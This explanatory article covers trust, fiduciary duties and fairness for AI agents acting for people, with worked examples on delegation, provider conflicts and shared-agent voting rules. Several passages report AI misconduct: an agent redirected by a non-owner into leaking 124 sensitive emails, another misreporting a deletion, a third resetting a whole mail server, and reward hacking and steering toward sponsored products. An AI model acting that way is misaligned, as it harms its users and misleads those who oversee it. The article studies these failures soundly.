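# Trust and fairness between people and the AI agents that act for them

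## What it means to trust an agent that acts for you

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying things, sending email or negotiating, rather than only giving advice. The person it acts for is its principal, a term economists and lawyers already used for anyone who hands a task to someone else. Researchers ask how far a principal can sensibly depend on an agent, given that nobody can check everything it does, and what counts as fair when its work affects several people who want different things.

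Suppose a person's television breaks. They give their agent a budget of 400 pounds, and it browses the shops, picks a set, pays for it and emails the seller to arrange delivery. The agent may still be working on the purchase weeks later. OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes an agent that notices a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. OpenAI sells these agents under the name Dots. Meta released a rival called Muse in the United States in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent for everyone. The open-source agent OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer.

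### From advice to action

A chatbot can help word an email, while an agent can in theory handle the whole exchange by receiving a colleague's message, working out a reply and sending it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). When an AI only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it, so a bad recommendation for a television does no harm until somebody buys the television. Delegation removes that step, so the principal has to judge both whether the output was right and whether the agent should have acted at all.

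In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five tasks on a study computer containing made-up documents. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent compared three internship offers and recommended one, trust averaged 3.95 and the wish for approval averaged 2.50. When it wrote an email to a professor and sent it without a preview, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. High stakes alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers classed checking which file to submit for a grade as the highest-stakes task, yet it scored 3.80 for trust and only 2.40 for approval, since the student could look at the file before doing anything with it. One participant who had told the agent to send the email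 still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction because an agent did more than its user would have authorised, even if the result was good. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against 4.30 or more for the others, so part of the lost trust may reflect a weaker email. The researchers also acknowledge that the email task and the file check differ in several ways. But all 20 participants named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest thing about the email task, which a poor draft would not explain.

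Providers, the companies that build or run agents, have designed their consumer products to stop for the user's approval. Meta says Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

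### Two accounts of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Most later work borrows this definition. Trusting an AI agent therefore means being willing to depend on it when you could be harmed and cannot fully check what it does.

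Mayer and colleagues traced this willingness partly to the truster's temperament and partly to three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain. In their example, a manager trusts an employee with technical analysis but would not send them to an important customer. Similarly, an agent that is excellent at comparing televisions may write clumsy emails to the shop. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". The buyer needs to believe that the agent picked the television for the buyer's sake and not for a seller's. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster accepts. An agent with integrity stays within the 400 pounds, asks before paying if it promised to, and tells the shop no lies that the buyer would be ashamed of. A shortfall in any of the three can undermine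 trust, though Mayer and colleagues left open how large a shortfall it takes to lose trust.

One definition of trust, written with people in mind, covers only a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Under this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Software that answers emails is harder to classify because it falls somewhere between an employee and the weather.

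In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines by replacing the three qualities with three kinds of information a person can have about an automatic system. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as how many of an agent's earlier purchases were sound, and it corresponds to ability. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the job, and it corresponds most closely to integrity. An agent that compared forty televisions and one that took the first advertised result may choose the same television, and only a view of the process would reveal the difference. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the present use fits that intent. It replaces benevolence because a machine has no intentions of its own but, in Lee and See's account, embodies those of its designers.

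Trust between people often starts from performance and develops into faith, but with machines the order can reverse. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. Someone who installs Muse after reading Meta's announcement is in much the same position, with plenty of information about the product's purpose but no track record to judge it by. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

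Trust also differs from reliance, which means handing over a task and accepting the result. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on other influences, such as workload or the effort of switching the system on. Either can occur without the other. For example, Muse's payment partner covers lost and damaged goods and free returns on eligible purchases, so a cautious buyer might let the agent shop without trusting it any more than before.

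Calibrated trust matches how dependable the agent is at the task. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability. Lee and See illustrate it with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits of using them. In a related pattern called algorithm aversion, people stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. Calibration also has to be specific, because "Do you trust them?" is, for Mayer and colleagues, an incomplete question until one adds "to do what?"

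### When delegating pays

How dependable an agent must be depends on what its errors cost. Let the agent get a task right with probability *p*, let a correct result save *b* pounds' worth of effort, and let an error cost *L* pounds. Handing over the task pays on average when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and saves effort worth 10 pounds when it is right. If an error costs 100 pounds, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.50 pounds. If an error costs 300 pounds, there is an expected loss of 5.50 pounds (9.50 − 15.00). The agent breaks even when an error costs 190 pounds. It is equally dependable in both cases, but a sensible person would use it only in the first. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person similarly weighs trust in the other party against the risk they see in the situation, and goes ahead if the trust is greater.

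Misjudging an agent's reliability costs money. If each error costs 100 pounds, the agent is worth using only if it gets more than about 91% of tasks right. Someone who thinks it gets 95% right when the true figure is 90% will use it expecting to gain 4.50 pounds a task, but will lose 1 pound a task on average. Someone who thinks the figure is 90% when it is really 95% will do the work by hand and miss out on an average gain of 4.50 pounds a task.

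Checking an agent's work and being able to undo its mistakes both change the calculation. A check might take 2 pounds' worth of time and catch four errors in five, and a person who catches an error would then do the job in the usual way. Or there might be no check, but the buyer could reverse a mistake for 40 pounds, for example by returning the item to the shop.

| Expected result per task, in pounds | Error costs 100 | Error costs 300 |
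|---|---|---|
| No check, no undo | +4.50 | −5.50 |
| Check that catches 80% of errors | +6.50 | +4.50 |
| Undo, buyer notices every error | +7.50 | +7.50 |
| Undo, buyer notices half the errors in time | +6.00 | +1.00 |

The check makes the 300-pound task worth delegating. It isn't worth doing when an error would cost less than 50 pounds, because it would then save less, on average, than the 2 pounds it costs. The right to undo is most useful to people who notice mistakes in time, so a return window does little for someone who never opens the box. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility among the features that should govern how a task is delegated, and it treats drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible. The paper also points out that closely monitoring a high-consequence task can cost so much that a human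 delegate is cheaper.

The formula depends on what counts as an error. An email that reads well but that the principal would never have authorised should count among the 5%, though the harm it does is hard to express in pounds. Lee and See argue that expected-value calculation is useful for judging how much trust is warranted but usually doesn't describe how people come to trust, which depends more on feeling, rough categories and what other people say. For instance, people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one study gossip that understated the false-alarm rate was enough to counteract this effect.

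### Where fairness comes in

The sums above count only the principal's gains and losses, but an agent's actions can also affect other people. OpenAI suggests that a dot could spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts, and someone will have to take the bad ones. Distributive fairness is fairness in who gets what, which here means whether the bad shifts are shared evenly or go to the people who mind them least. Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, including who gets a hearing and who can object. An even rota is fair in the distributive sense, but may not be fair in the procedural sense if nobody consulted the volunteers. Volunteers might also agree to an uneven rota after a proper discussion.

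Fairness also matters to trust. Mayer and colleagues write that people judge another party's integrity partly by whether they believe it has a sense of justice. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in their organisation, as distinct from trust in their supervisor, depended on how much support and justice they perceived.

If the volunteers all use the dot that draws up the rota, it is a shared agent, meaning that it serves several principals at once. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, already includes specialist dots for organisations, where colleagues often have competing claims. Benevolence is harder for a shared agent because helping one principal can harm another. Mayer and colleagues imagined a manager who keeps finding resources for one employee to the detriment of others, and they doubted that even the favoured employee could feel secure.

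If the dot works for the organiser alone, the volunteers are its counterparties, the people on the other side of a deal or conversation whom it does not represent. The dot is then a representing agent, one that acts for a single principal in dealings with others. Its principal will expect it to advance their interests and keep their confidences even under pressure, much as the law expects of a human agent with a duty of loyalty. Eventually two representing agents will face each other. Meta advertises that Muse can sell a car for more, and the buyer pays whatever extra the seller gains. If the seller does better because their agent is more capable, that difference in outcome is an agent quality gap. People have always hired better and worse negotiators, so such a gap is not obviously unfair, but it could come to affect every small purchase and not only the occasional lawsuit.

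The provider can have a stake of its own even when there is only one principal. In what economists call the principal-agent problem, whoever does the work may have different motives from the person who assigned it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents have no hidden agenda, although they note that models in controlled tests have pursued one and that flawed training objectives can have a similar effect. A provider can have a conflict of interest even without these faults in its agent. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its promise that Muse does not share conversations with its ad systems matters. That promise does not address whether the agent's search should rank a commercial partner's television higher, which a buyer would find hard to detect from a single purchase.

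The evidence comes from legal and philosophical argument, surveys, laboratory experiments, tests of the models themselves, market trials, and records and reports of real use. No single method covers both trust and reliance. Mayer and colleagues held that researchers have to measure trust by asking people how willing they are to be vulnerable, and risk-taking by observing what people do. A survey can therefore find deep suspicion of agents while usage records show people giving agents access to their inboxes, and both can be correct.

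## What an agent owes the person it acts for

Different motives do harm mainly when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, which is usually the case. This is the principal-agent problem. Economists distinguish hidden information (facts the agent has and the principal lacks) from hidden action (work the agent does or skips out of sight). Both are hard to eliminate because people delegate to someone who knows more or has more time. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control.

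Suppose someone tells their agent to cancel a streaming subscription that costs 14 pounds a month, and the service's chatbot offers half price for six months instead. The agent has read the terms of the offer and the customer hasn't, which is hidden information. The customer also can't see whether the agent pressed for the cancellation or gave up at the first obstacle, which is hidden action. If the agent reports only that the subscription now costs 7 pounds, the customer can't tell whether it got a good deal or failed at the job.

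### Pay, reputation and liability

People use pay, reputation and liability to align the interests of those they hire with their own. An estate agent paid a percentage of the sale price earns more when the house sells for more, and one who cheats clients may lose future business and have to pay damages. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that all of these work through self-interest. Software has no income, reputation or savings to lose, so the threat of losing them cannot deter it.

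Training is the closest equivalent to pay for software, and like a badly designed bonus, it can reward the wrong behavior. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting loopholes in the measure its designers chose. If training rewarded an agent for closing cancellation requests quickly, the agent might learn to accept the first offer and mark the request as closed.

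The human remedies still apply to the provider, which can lose customers and money. Reputation should work reasonably well for failures that customers notice, such as a cancellation that never went through, but much less well when the failure looks like a favour, as a discount can.

Liability is hard to assign when several companies are involved. One firm may train the model, another host it and a third build the product around it. Cheong and colleagues argue that without internal records an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful result came from poor testing, a risk the company knew about or a deliberate compromise to prevent something worse. Under the American legal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Courts decide what falls within that scope partly by asking whether the employee was serving a personal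 purpose. The scope can also depend on the job, so getting drunk during working hours can fall within it for a seaman but not for a truck driver. Neither personal purpose nor drunkenness explains why an AI agent left a subscription running, so these tests give a court little to go on. Cheong and colleagues still keep the doctrine's underlying idea that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

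Software has one advantage over an employee, because a provider can test the same model on thousands of trial cancellations before any customer uses it. Those tests are less useful if the agent behaves differently from one run to the next, and Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it consistently.

### The duties of a human agent

In the United States, an agency relationship arises when a principal indicates that another person (the agent) should act on their behalf, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps a right of control. The agent then owes the principal fiduciary duties, which are duties to put the principal's interests first. Cheong and colleagues take their list of these duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law that courts widely treat as authoritative.

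A human assistant who agreed to cancel the subscription would owe the customer loyalty, which rules out taking a secret commission from the streaming service. The assistant would also owe confidentiality, and so could not tell the service that the customer has just lost a job. The duty of disclosure, or candour, covers facts the customer would want to know, and the half-price offer is surely one of them. Care means doing the job as competently as other assistants would, such as by checking that the cancellation took effect. Obedience means staying within the authority the customer gave, so an assistant told to cancel could report the offer but not accept it. The duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and an agent who declines an instruction has to tell the principal.

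An agent may act for both sides only with the informed consent of both, because its duties to them would conflict. An assistant who also worked for the streaming service would learn the most the customer was willing to pay, and would then have a duty to the customer to keep it secret and a duty to the service to disclose it. Consent does not remove this conflict, but it lets each side withhold information or hire somebody else.

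Loyalty also does not excuse lying to third parties. Human agents are personally liable to them for fraud and misrepresentation, even when acting within their authority. The assistant may refuse to tell the service why the customer is leaving, but it may not avoid a cancellation fee by falsely claiming that the customer is moving abroad.

### Who owes these duties when the agent is software

Cheong and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents assume the agent will put them first, keep their secrets and report truthfully on its work. Marketing and the word "agent" both encourage this assumption. But the user has not entered an agency relationship in the legal sense and has no clear path to redress if the agent acts against their interests.

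Part of the argument is that no single company fits the role of legal agent, because the model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the user all shape what the software does. The rest concerns whether the software could perform an agent's duties if it had them. Loyalty is difficult because an AI agent handles the text on a web page in much the same way as its user's instructions, so an outsider can sometimes redirect it. Cheong and colleagues draw several cases from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026). One agent handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. Another said it had deleted certain names after removing them from one file, without distinguishing that file from the rest of what it could read. The names were still in its working context. A third reset an entire mail server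 to delete a single email.

These failures are serious, but they undermine some duties more than others. On disclosure, Cheong and colleagues rely partly on research showing that a model's written reasoning does not faithfully record how it reached its answer. But a customer cancelling a subscription mostly needs to know what the service offered, what the agent replied and who is paying whom. A log and a list of commissions would provide that without any insight into how the model works. The objection about care is stronger. Courts judge a lawyer or a broker against what a reasonable member of the profession would have done, and licensing exams and decades of malpractice cases have roughly settled what that is. Benchmarks for AI agents rank models but do not establish what conduct is acceptable.

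The company behind a piece of software might be a fiduciary even if the software cannot be. Balkin proposed in 2015 that technology companies holding large amounts of personal data should be treated as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a financial adviser. Richards and Hartzog argued in 2021 that a duty of loyalty would address the imbalance of power between platforms and users better than asking people to consent to privacy notices. Khan and Pozen published a sceptical reply to Balkin in 2019. According to Cheong and colleagues, the proposals remained largely academic, partly because platforms did not fit the law of agency well. A social network serves many people with conflicting interests and seldom receives a specific task from any of them.

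That objection is weaker for AI agents, because a customer who asks an agent to cancel something has delegated a specific task. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is also a precedent for placing duties on firms. It imposes fiduciary and disclosure requirements on American advisory firms and divides responsibilities among advisers, brokers and the custodians who hold the assets.

One argument against a fiduciary duty is that undivided loyalty could be dangerous. Cheong and colleagues warn of an "AI henchman" that ignores its provider's safeguards in order to serve its user. A duty modelled on the one human agents owe would not require this, since human agents need not follow unlawful instructions. But providers also forbid some things that are legal, and a court would have to decide which of those restrictions a loyal provider could keep. Scale is a harder problem. If one Muse user sells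 a car to another, Meta's software acts for both buyer and seller. Under a strict duty, Meta would need informed consent from both, and ticking a box months earlier would hardly count as that.

The case is strongest for a narrow duty on providers covering secret profits, confidentiality and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A company decides whether to take a commission or reuse a customer's data, but it cannot fully predict how well its agent will argue with a chatbot. For mistakes in the agent's performance, Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for defined categories of harm, so the injured person need not prove fault. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who lack information.

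### When handing over a task is legitimate

Legal duties govern how an agent behaves once it has a task. Mateescu, a researcher at the Sorbonne, asks what makes handing over the task legitimate. He considers a handover legitimate if it leaves the user able to supervise, revise and judge. He proposes five conditions, each with a question an auditor could ask.

| Condition | Question | Cancelling the subscription |
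|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can the user decide which activities to delegate, and change that decision? | The customer asked for this cancellation; broad consent at sign-up would not be enough |
| Bounded scope | Does the agent's authority have clear limits? | It may end this subscription but not accept a new deal |
| Intelligible oversight | Can the user reconstruct what the agent did and why? | A record shows the offer, the agent's reply and the confirmation |
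| Contestability | Can the user interrupt, challenge or reverse the action? | The agent pauses before the last step, or the customer can restore the account |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Does the user keep enough involvement to supervise and judge? | The customer regularly reviews a list of what they pay for |

The last condition is the least familiar, and the evidence for it is thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people by Gerlich (2025), in which frequent users of AI tools tended to do worse on critical thinking. The survey did not study agents, and it cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first. Few people would miss being good at arguing with a streaming service's chatbot, but they might miss knowing what leaves their bank account each month, which also lets them notice an agent's mistakes. However, each review or confirmation uses some of the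 time that delegating was meant to save.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as something that involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. Human organisations link authority to responsibility, so a manager who can sign contracts also answers for them. That link breaks easily with software, because a customer can give an agent authority by sharing a password, but the agent cannot answer for anything in the way a manager does.

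Their remedy is to settle as much as possible beforehand. Under what they call contract-first decomposition, nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result, and a task that is too vague to verify is broken into smaller ones. Cancelling a subscription would qualify, because the user can check that a confirmation arrives and that the next monthly charge does not, but getting better value from one's subscriptions would be too vague. The contract would also set penalties for a breach and give the party doing the work some protection, such as compensation if the delegator cancels the task.

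Tomašev and colleagues also borrow from the study of organisations the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Suppose the customer says "stop me paying so much for this", and the agent passes the job to a second agent that specialises in subscriptions. The second agent might reasonably read the instruction as a request for a discount. Each step looks harmless, but the customer ends up with six more months of a service they wanted to leave. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and check when a request seems safe but is ambiguous in context.

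If the service confirms the cancellation but charges another 14 pounds anyway, Mateescu's conditions would let the customer see what happened and dispute it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a contract that would identify which party had failed and trigger a penalty. But somebody has to pay the penalty, and they concede that existing frameworks lack satisfactory liability mechanisms. Mateescu's conditions concern only the agent's user, so a flatmate who shares the account and loses a saved watchlist has no say under any of the five.

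### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules about whom a model serves. The main one at OpenAI is its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

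Under the Spec's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The streaming service could build its chatbot on the same OpenAI model that powers the customer's agent. In the chatbot, the service is the developer, so its instructions outrank the customer's. The same model could therefore try to keep the customer from leaving when it runs the service's chatbot, and help them leave when it acts as their agent.

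In March 2026, OpenAI defended the chain of command by arguing that the alternative would give the company too much moral power. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

The new text pays more attention to what users mean as well as what they literally ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model should consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and may raise them, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. If the customer is cancelling in anger over a price rise, the agent could mention that rejoining will cost more, but could not keep the subscription running on the expectation that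 the customer would regret cancelling. This comes close to the human duties of candour and obedience, and would prevent some delegation regret. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

People other than the user get some protection too. Newsroom America reports that care, as OpenAI uses the term, includes considering the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. This protection may have weakened in one respect. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. He also relays an AI model's opinion that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

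The Spec also covers confidences. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and, in a separate one, asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should leave the pregnancy out. A human agent's duty of confidentiality would require the same.

An agent dealing with a counterparty has to keep its user's confidences without lying. Newsroom America summarises the Spec's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent could satisfy this while declining to tell the streaming service why the customer is leaving, but inventing a move abroad would violate it. How much the service can rely on this depends on who can change the rule. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that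 most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection. The service gets little assurance from a default that the customer's side can switch off.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models takes another approach. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October rewrite may have widened the difference. A counterparty can look up a rule and see who may override it. An agent with an honest character, if training really produces one, should also act honestly in situations that no rule anticipated, but a stranger can't inspect that character during a negotiation. Both documents state aims, and OpenAI acknowledges, as Constantin reports, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

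### The provider's own interests

A model could follow all of these rules and still serve its user badly if the provider earned money from the other side. Cheong and colleagues compare this with a property broker who steers clients towards homes that pay a higher commission. An AI provider might favour commercial partners, use customers' conversations to train other products, or quietly give cheaper accounts a worse service. The agent can serve the provider's interests without saying anything false, for example by leaving out an option or presenting one more warmly. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

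Mateescu's five conditions might not expose such a conflict. The customer might authorise the agent to accept any discount of at least half, then read an accurate log and approve the deal, without learning that the streaming service pays the provider for each customer who stays.

Some of a provider's interests also serve the user. An earlier version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and users often benefit when a company worries about lawsuits. Revenue from third parties is more troublesome. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI described a commitment to optimise its models for users' benefit and not for revenue. It also explained that some of its commitments concern the intent behind training and go beyond behaviour that anyone can directly measure, so customers have to take such promises largely on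 trust.

Cheong and colleagues want providers to state plainly that an agent is not a fiduciary, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. Companies could do this at once, and it would correct the false impression that the agent is one. But disclosure resembles the system of notice and consent that Richards and Hartzog hoped a duty of loyalty would replace, and it gives customers no way to recover losses if the agent favours someone else. A second proposal is conflict documentation, a record of each time the provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals.

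Simple arithmetic shows why such records matter. Suppose the streaming service pays the provider 20 pounds for every customer who accepts the half-price offer. The customer pays 42 pounds over six months for viewing worth 30 pounds to them, and so loses 12. Steering customers towards the offer is profitable for the provider whenever

*c* > *q* × *P*,

where *c* is the commission, *q* the chance that the steering comes to light and *P* what the provider must then pay.

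| What the provider must pay if caught | Expected cost if 1 case in 4 comes to light | Expected cost if 4 in 5 come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's loss (£12) | £3.00 | £9.60 |
| Commission (£20) | £5.00 | £16.00 |
| Both (£32) | £8.00 | £25.60 |

Only the last figure exceeds the 20-pound commission. Agency law already allows a principal to recover both compensation and the agent's profit from a breach, so the larger penalty has a precedent. Without good records, though, even that penalty would not deter the provider. Few customers would sue over 12 pounds even with good records, so enforcement would fall to regulators or group claims.

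A legislature could instead forbid providers from taking money from the businesses their agents deal with, much as California's Talent Agencies Act bars talent agents from sharing fees with the employers who hire their clients. That would remove the incentive for steering without anyone having to detect it. But providers would lose that income and would probably charge users more.

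## How an agent can weigh people whose interests conflict

Loyalty is little help to a shared agent when its principals' interests conflict, because it owes loyalty to each of them. Suppose Ana and Ben run a stall together at a weekly market and share an agent that books their slot. Each has scored three possible slots from 0 to 10.

| | Saturday morning (X) | Saturday afternoon (Y) | Sunday (Z) |
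|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the shared agent's problem as a weighted sum. Among the actions that the rules allow, the agent should choose the action *a* with the highest value of

*w*₁ × *U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂ × *U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ × *U*ₙ(*a*).

Each *U* is a principal's utility, a number measuring how well the action serves that person, and each *w* is the weight the agent gives them. The rules cover authority and privacy. The agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone more senior, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. It may not break a rule, however much doing so would increase the sum. If Ben has told the agent that he has hospital appointments on Saturday mornings, it can score that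 slot low for him but can't tell Ana why.

With equal weights, the agent books Saturday morning, which scores 12, compared with 11 for Saturday afternoon and 10 for Sunday. Ben gets the slot he likes least. If Ana's weight is 1, the agent books Saturday morning when Ben's weight is below 1.5, Saturday afternoon when it is between 1.5 and 2, and Sunday when it is above 2.

### Where the weights come from

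Yang and colleagues take the weights in their formula as given. They test the formula on simple cases, such as a strict order of authority or equal weights for everyone invited to a meeting, and leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes software that computes the weights from rank. It converts each user's authority level into a priority score, then divides that score by the total for all users. The score can be proportional to the level or to its square. Suppose Ben organises the market and has level 5, while Ana has level 3. If the score is proportional to the level, Ben's weight is 1.67 times Ana's and the agent books Saturday afternoon. If it is proportional to the square, his weight is 2.78 times hers and the agent books Sunday. Ben and Ana are unlikely to know about the technical setting that determines which day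 they work.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how each person uses the scale. Ben may score cautiously, giving a 5 where Ana would give a 15. Tripling his scores to correct for this changes the totals to 16, 19 and 20, so the agent books Sunday, although nobody's preferences have changed.

An agent could rescale everyone's scores to the same total. Ben's would then count double, and Saturday afternoon would tie with Sunday. Or it could set each person's worst slot to 0 and their best to 1. Saturday afternoon would then win with 1.07, against 1 for each of the other two slots. Both methods give Ben's preferences as much weight as Ana's even if he hardly minds which slot he gets, so they may be less fair than they sound.

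### Other rules for choosing

Adding up utilities is the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule, which comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies people's gains over their fallbacks. A fallback is what someone would get if there were no agreement. The agent chooses the action that maximises

(*U*_Ana − *d*_Ana) × (*U*_Ben − *d*_Ben),

where *d* is the fallback. The maximin rule chooses the action whose worst-off person does best. If both fallbacks are 0, the three rules choose three different slots.

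| | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 10 | Saturday morning |
| Nash product | 20 | 28 | 25 | Saturday afternoon |
| Worst-off person's score | 2 | 4 | 5 | Sunday |

The Nash rule avoids the problem of scale, because tripling Ben's scores triples every product and leaves the order the same. The maximin rule, however, switches to Saturday afternoon when Ben's scores are tripled, because Ana now looks worst off on Sunday.

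The Nash rule's weakness is that its result depends on each person's fallback. If another stall offers Ana a place worth 5 to her, her gains shrink to 5, 2 and 0, the products become 10, 8 and 0, and the agent books Saturday morning. Ana gets her favourite slot because she has another offer. People expect that in a negotiation between strangers, where nobody has to accept less than they could get elsewhere. It is harder to defend in a shared agent, because it favours whoever has the best alternatives, and someone with fewer may need the slot more.

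Maximin protects that person no matter how much everyone else loses. It would take 5 points from Ana to give Ben 1, as long as Ben stayed worse off than Ana. How far an agent should go to protect the worst-off person is a question of distributive fairness, which the agent can't answer from the scores alone.

### Why people would misreport

All three rules depend on honest scores. Under the sum rule, Ben does better by reporting 0, 0 and 10. The totals become 10, 7 and 15, so the agent books Sunday. That is worth 5 to Ben, up from the 2 he got by telling the truth, while Ana drops from 10 to 5. If she responds by reporting 10, 0 and 0, Saturday morning and Sunday tie at 10, and Saturday afternoon, the compromise, gets a total of 0.

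Lying can change the result under the other rules too. Ben's lie also changes the Nash rule's result to Sunday. Ana's lie changes the maximin rule's result to Saturday morning, because every other slot would appear to leave her with nothing.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no formula will fix this. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. A procedure that allows three or more outcomes and doesn't use chance is straightforward only if one person dictates the result. In 1978 he extended the theorem to procedures that use chance, showing that the straightforward ones are lotteries over procedures that either allow only two outcomes or leave the choice to one person.

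Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) applied Gibbard's theorem to AI in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person and has to learn their goals from what they do. A single person shares a goal with the robot, so they have good reason to teach it well. When there are several principals, each has a reason to act in ways that misrepresent their goals.

In a simulation on a five-by-six grid, the robot watched two people's routes, inferred a single set of goals from them and acted on it. The second person did best by walking the route they preferred when the two people's goals overlapped, but did better with a misleading route when the goals had nothing in common. In a second paper under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that for one widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the best misleading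 route. An agent therefore can't rely on such routes being hard to find, and people with agents of their own could presumably ask them to find one.

Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Pranksters sent it extreme racist messages and changed its behaviour within a day. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where posting such messages would have consequences for them.

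Their remedy is for the agent to learn from choices that matter to the people making them. Ana and Ben could each book and work slots of their own for a while before the agent takes over. Anyone who books a slot they dislike to mislead the agent then has to work it. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a misleading booking loses them at least 1 point and can gain them at most 10 from the agent's later choice. If people care more than ten times as much about their own bookings as about the agent's, lying never benefits them. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement collegial.

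A ten-to-one ratio is a demanding requirement, and it leaves the agent little of the work to do. A weaker requirement still helps. In a vote among three options by three people, when voters cared as much about the act of voting as about the result, the share of preferences that give someone a reason to vote tactically fell from a third to a ninth.

The agent also learns only people's favourites from bookings. Ana would keep choosing Saturday morning and Ben Sunday, so the agent would never learn that both could live with Saturday afternoon. Fickinger and colleagues let people take turns choosing, but grant each person a given option only once. People then have to work down their lists, so the agent learns their full rankings. It does not learn how strongly anyone feels, so it can still fail to pick the option with the highest total score. The worst-case shortfall grows roughly with the square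 root of the number of options. This guarantee assumes that everyone's scores add up to the same total, which is one of the rescalings that gave Ben double weight.

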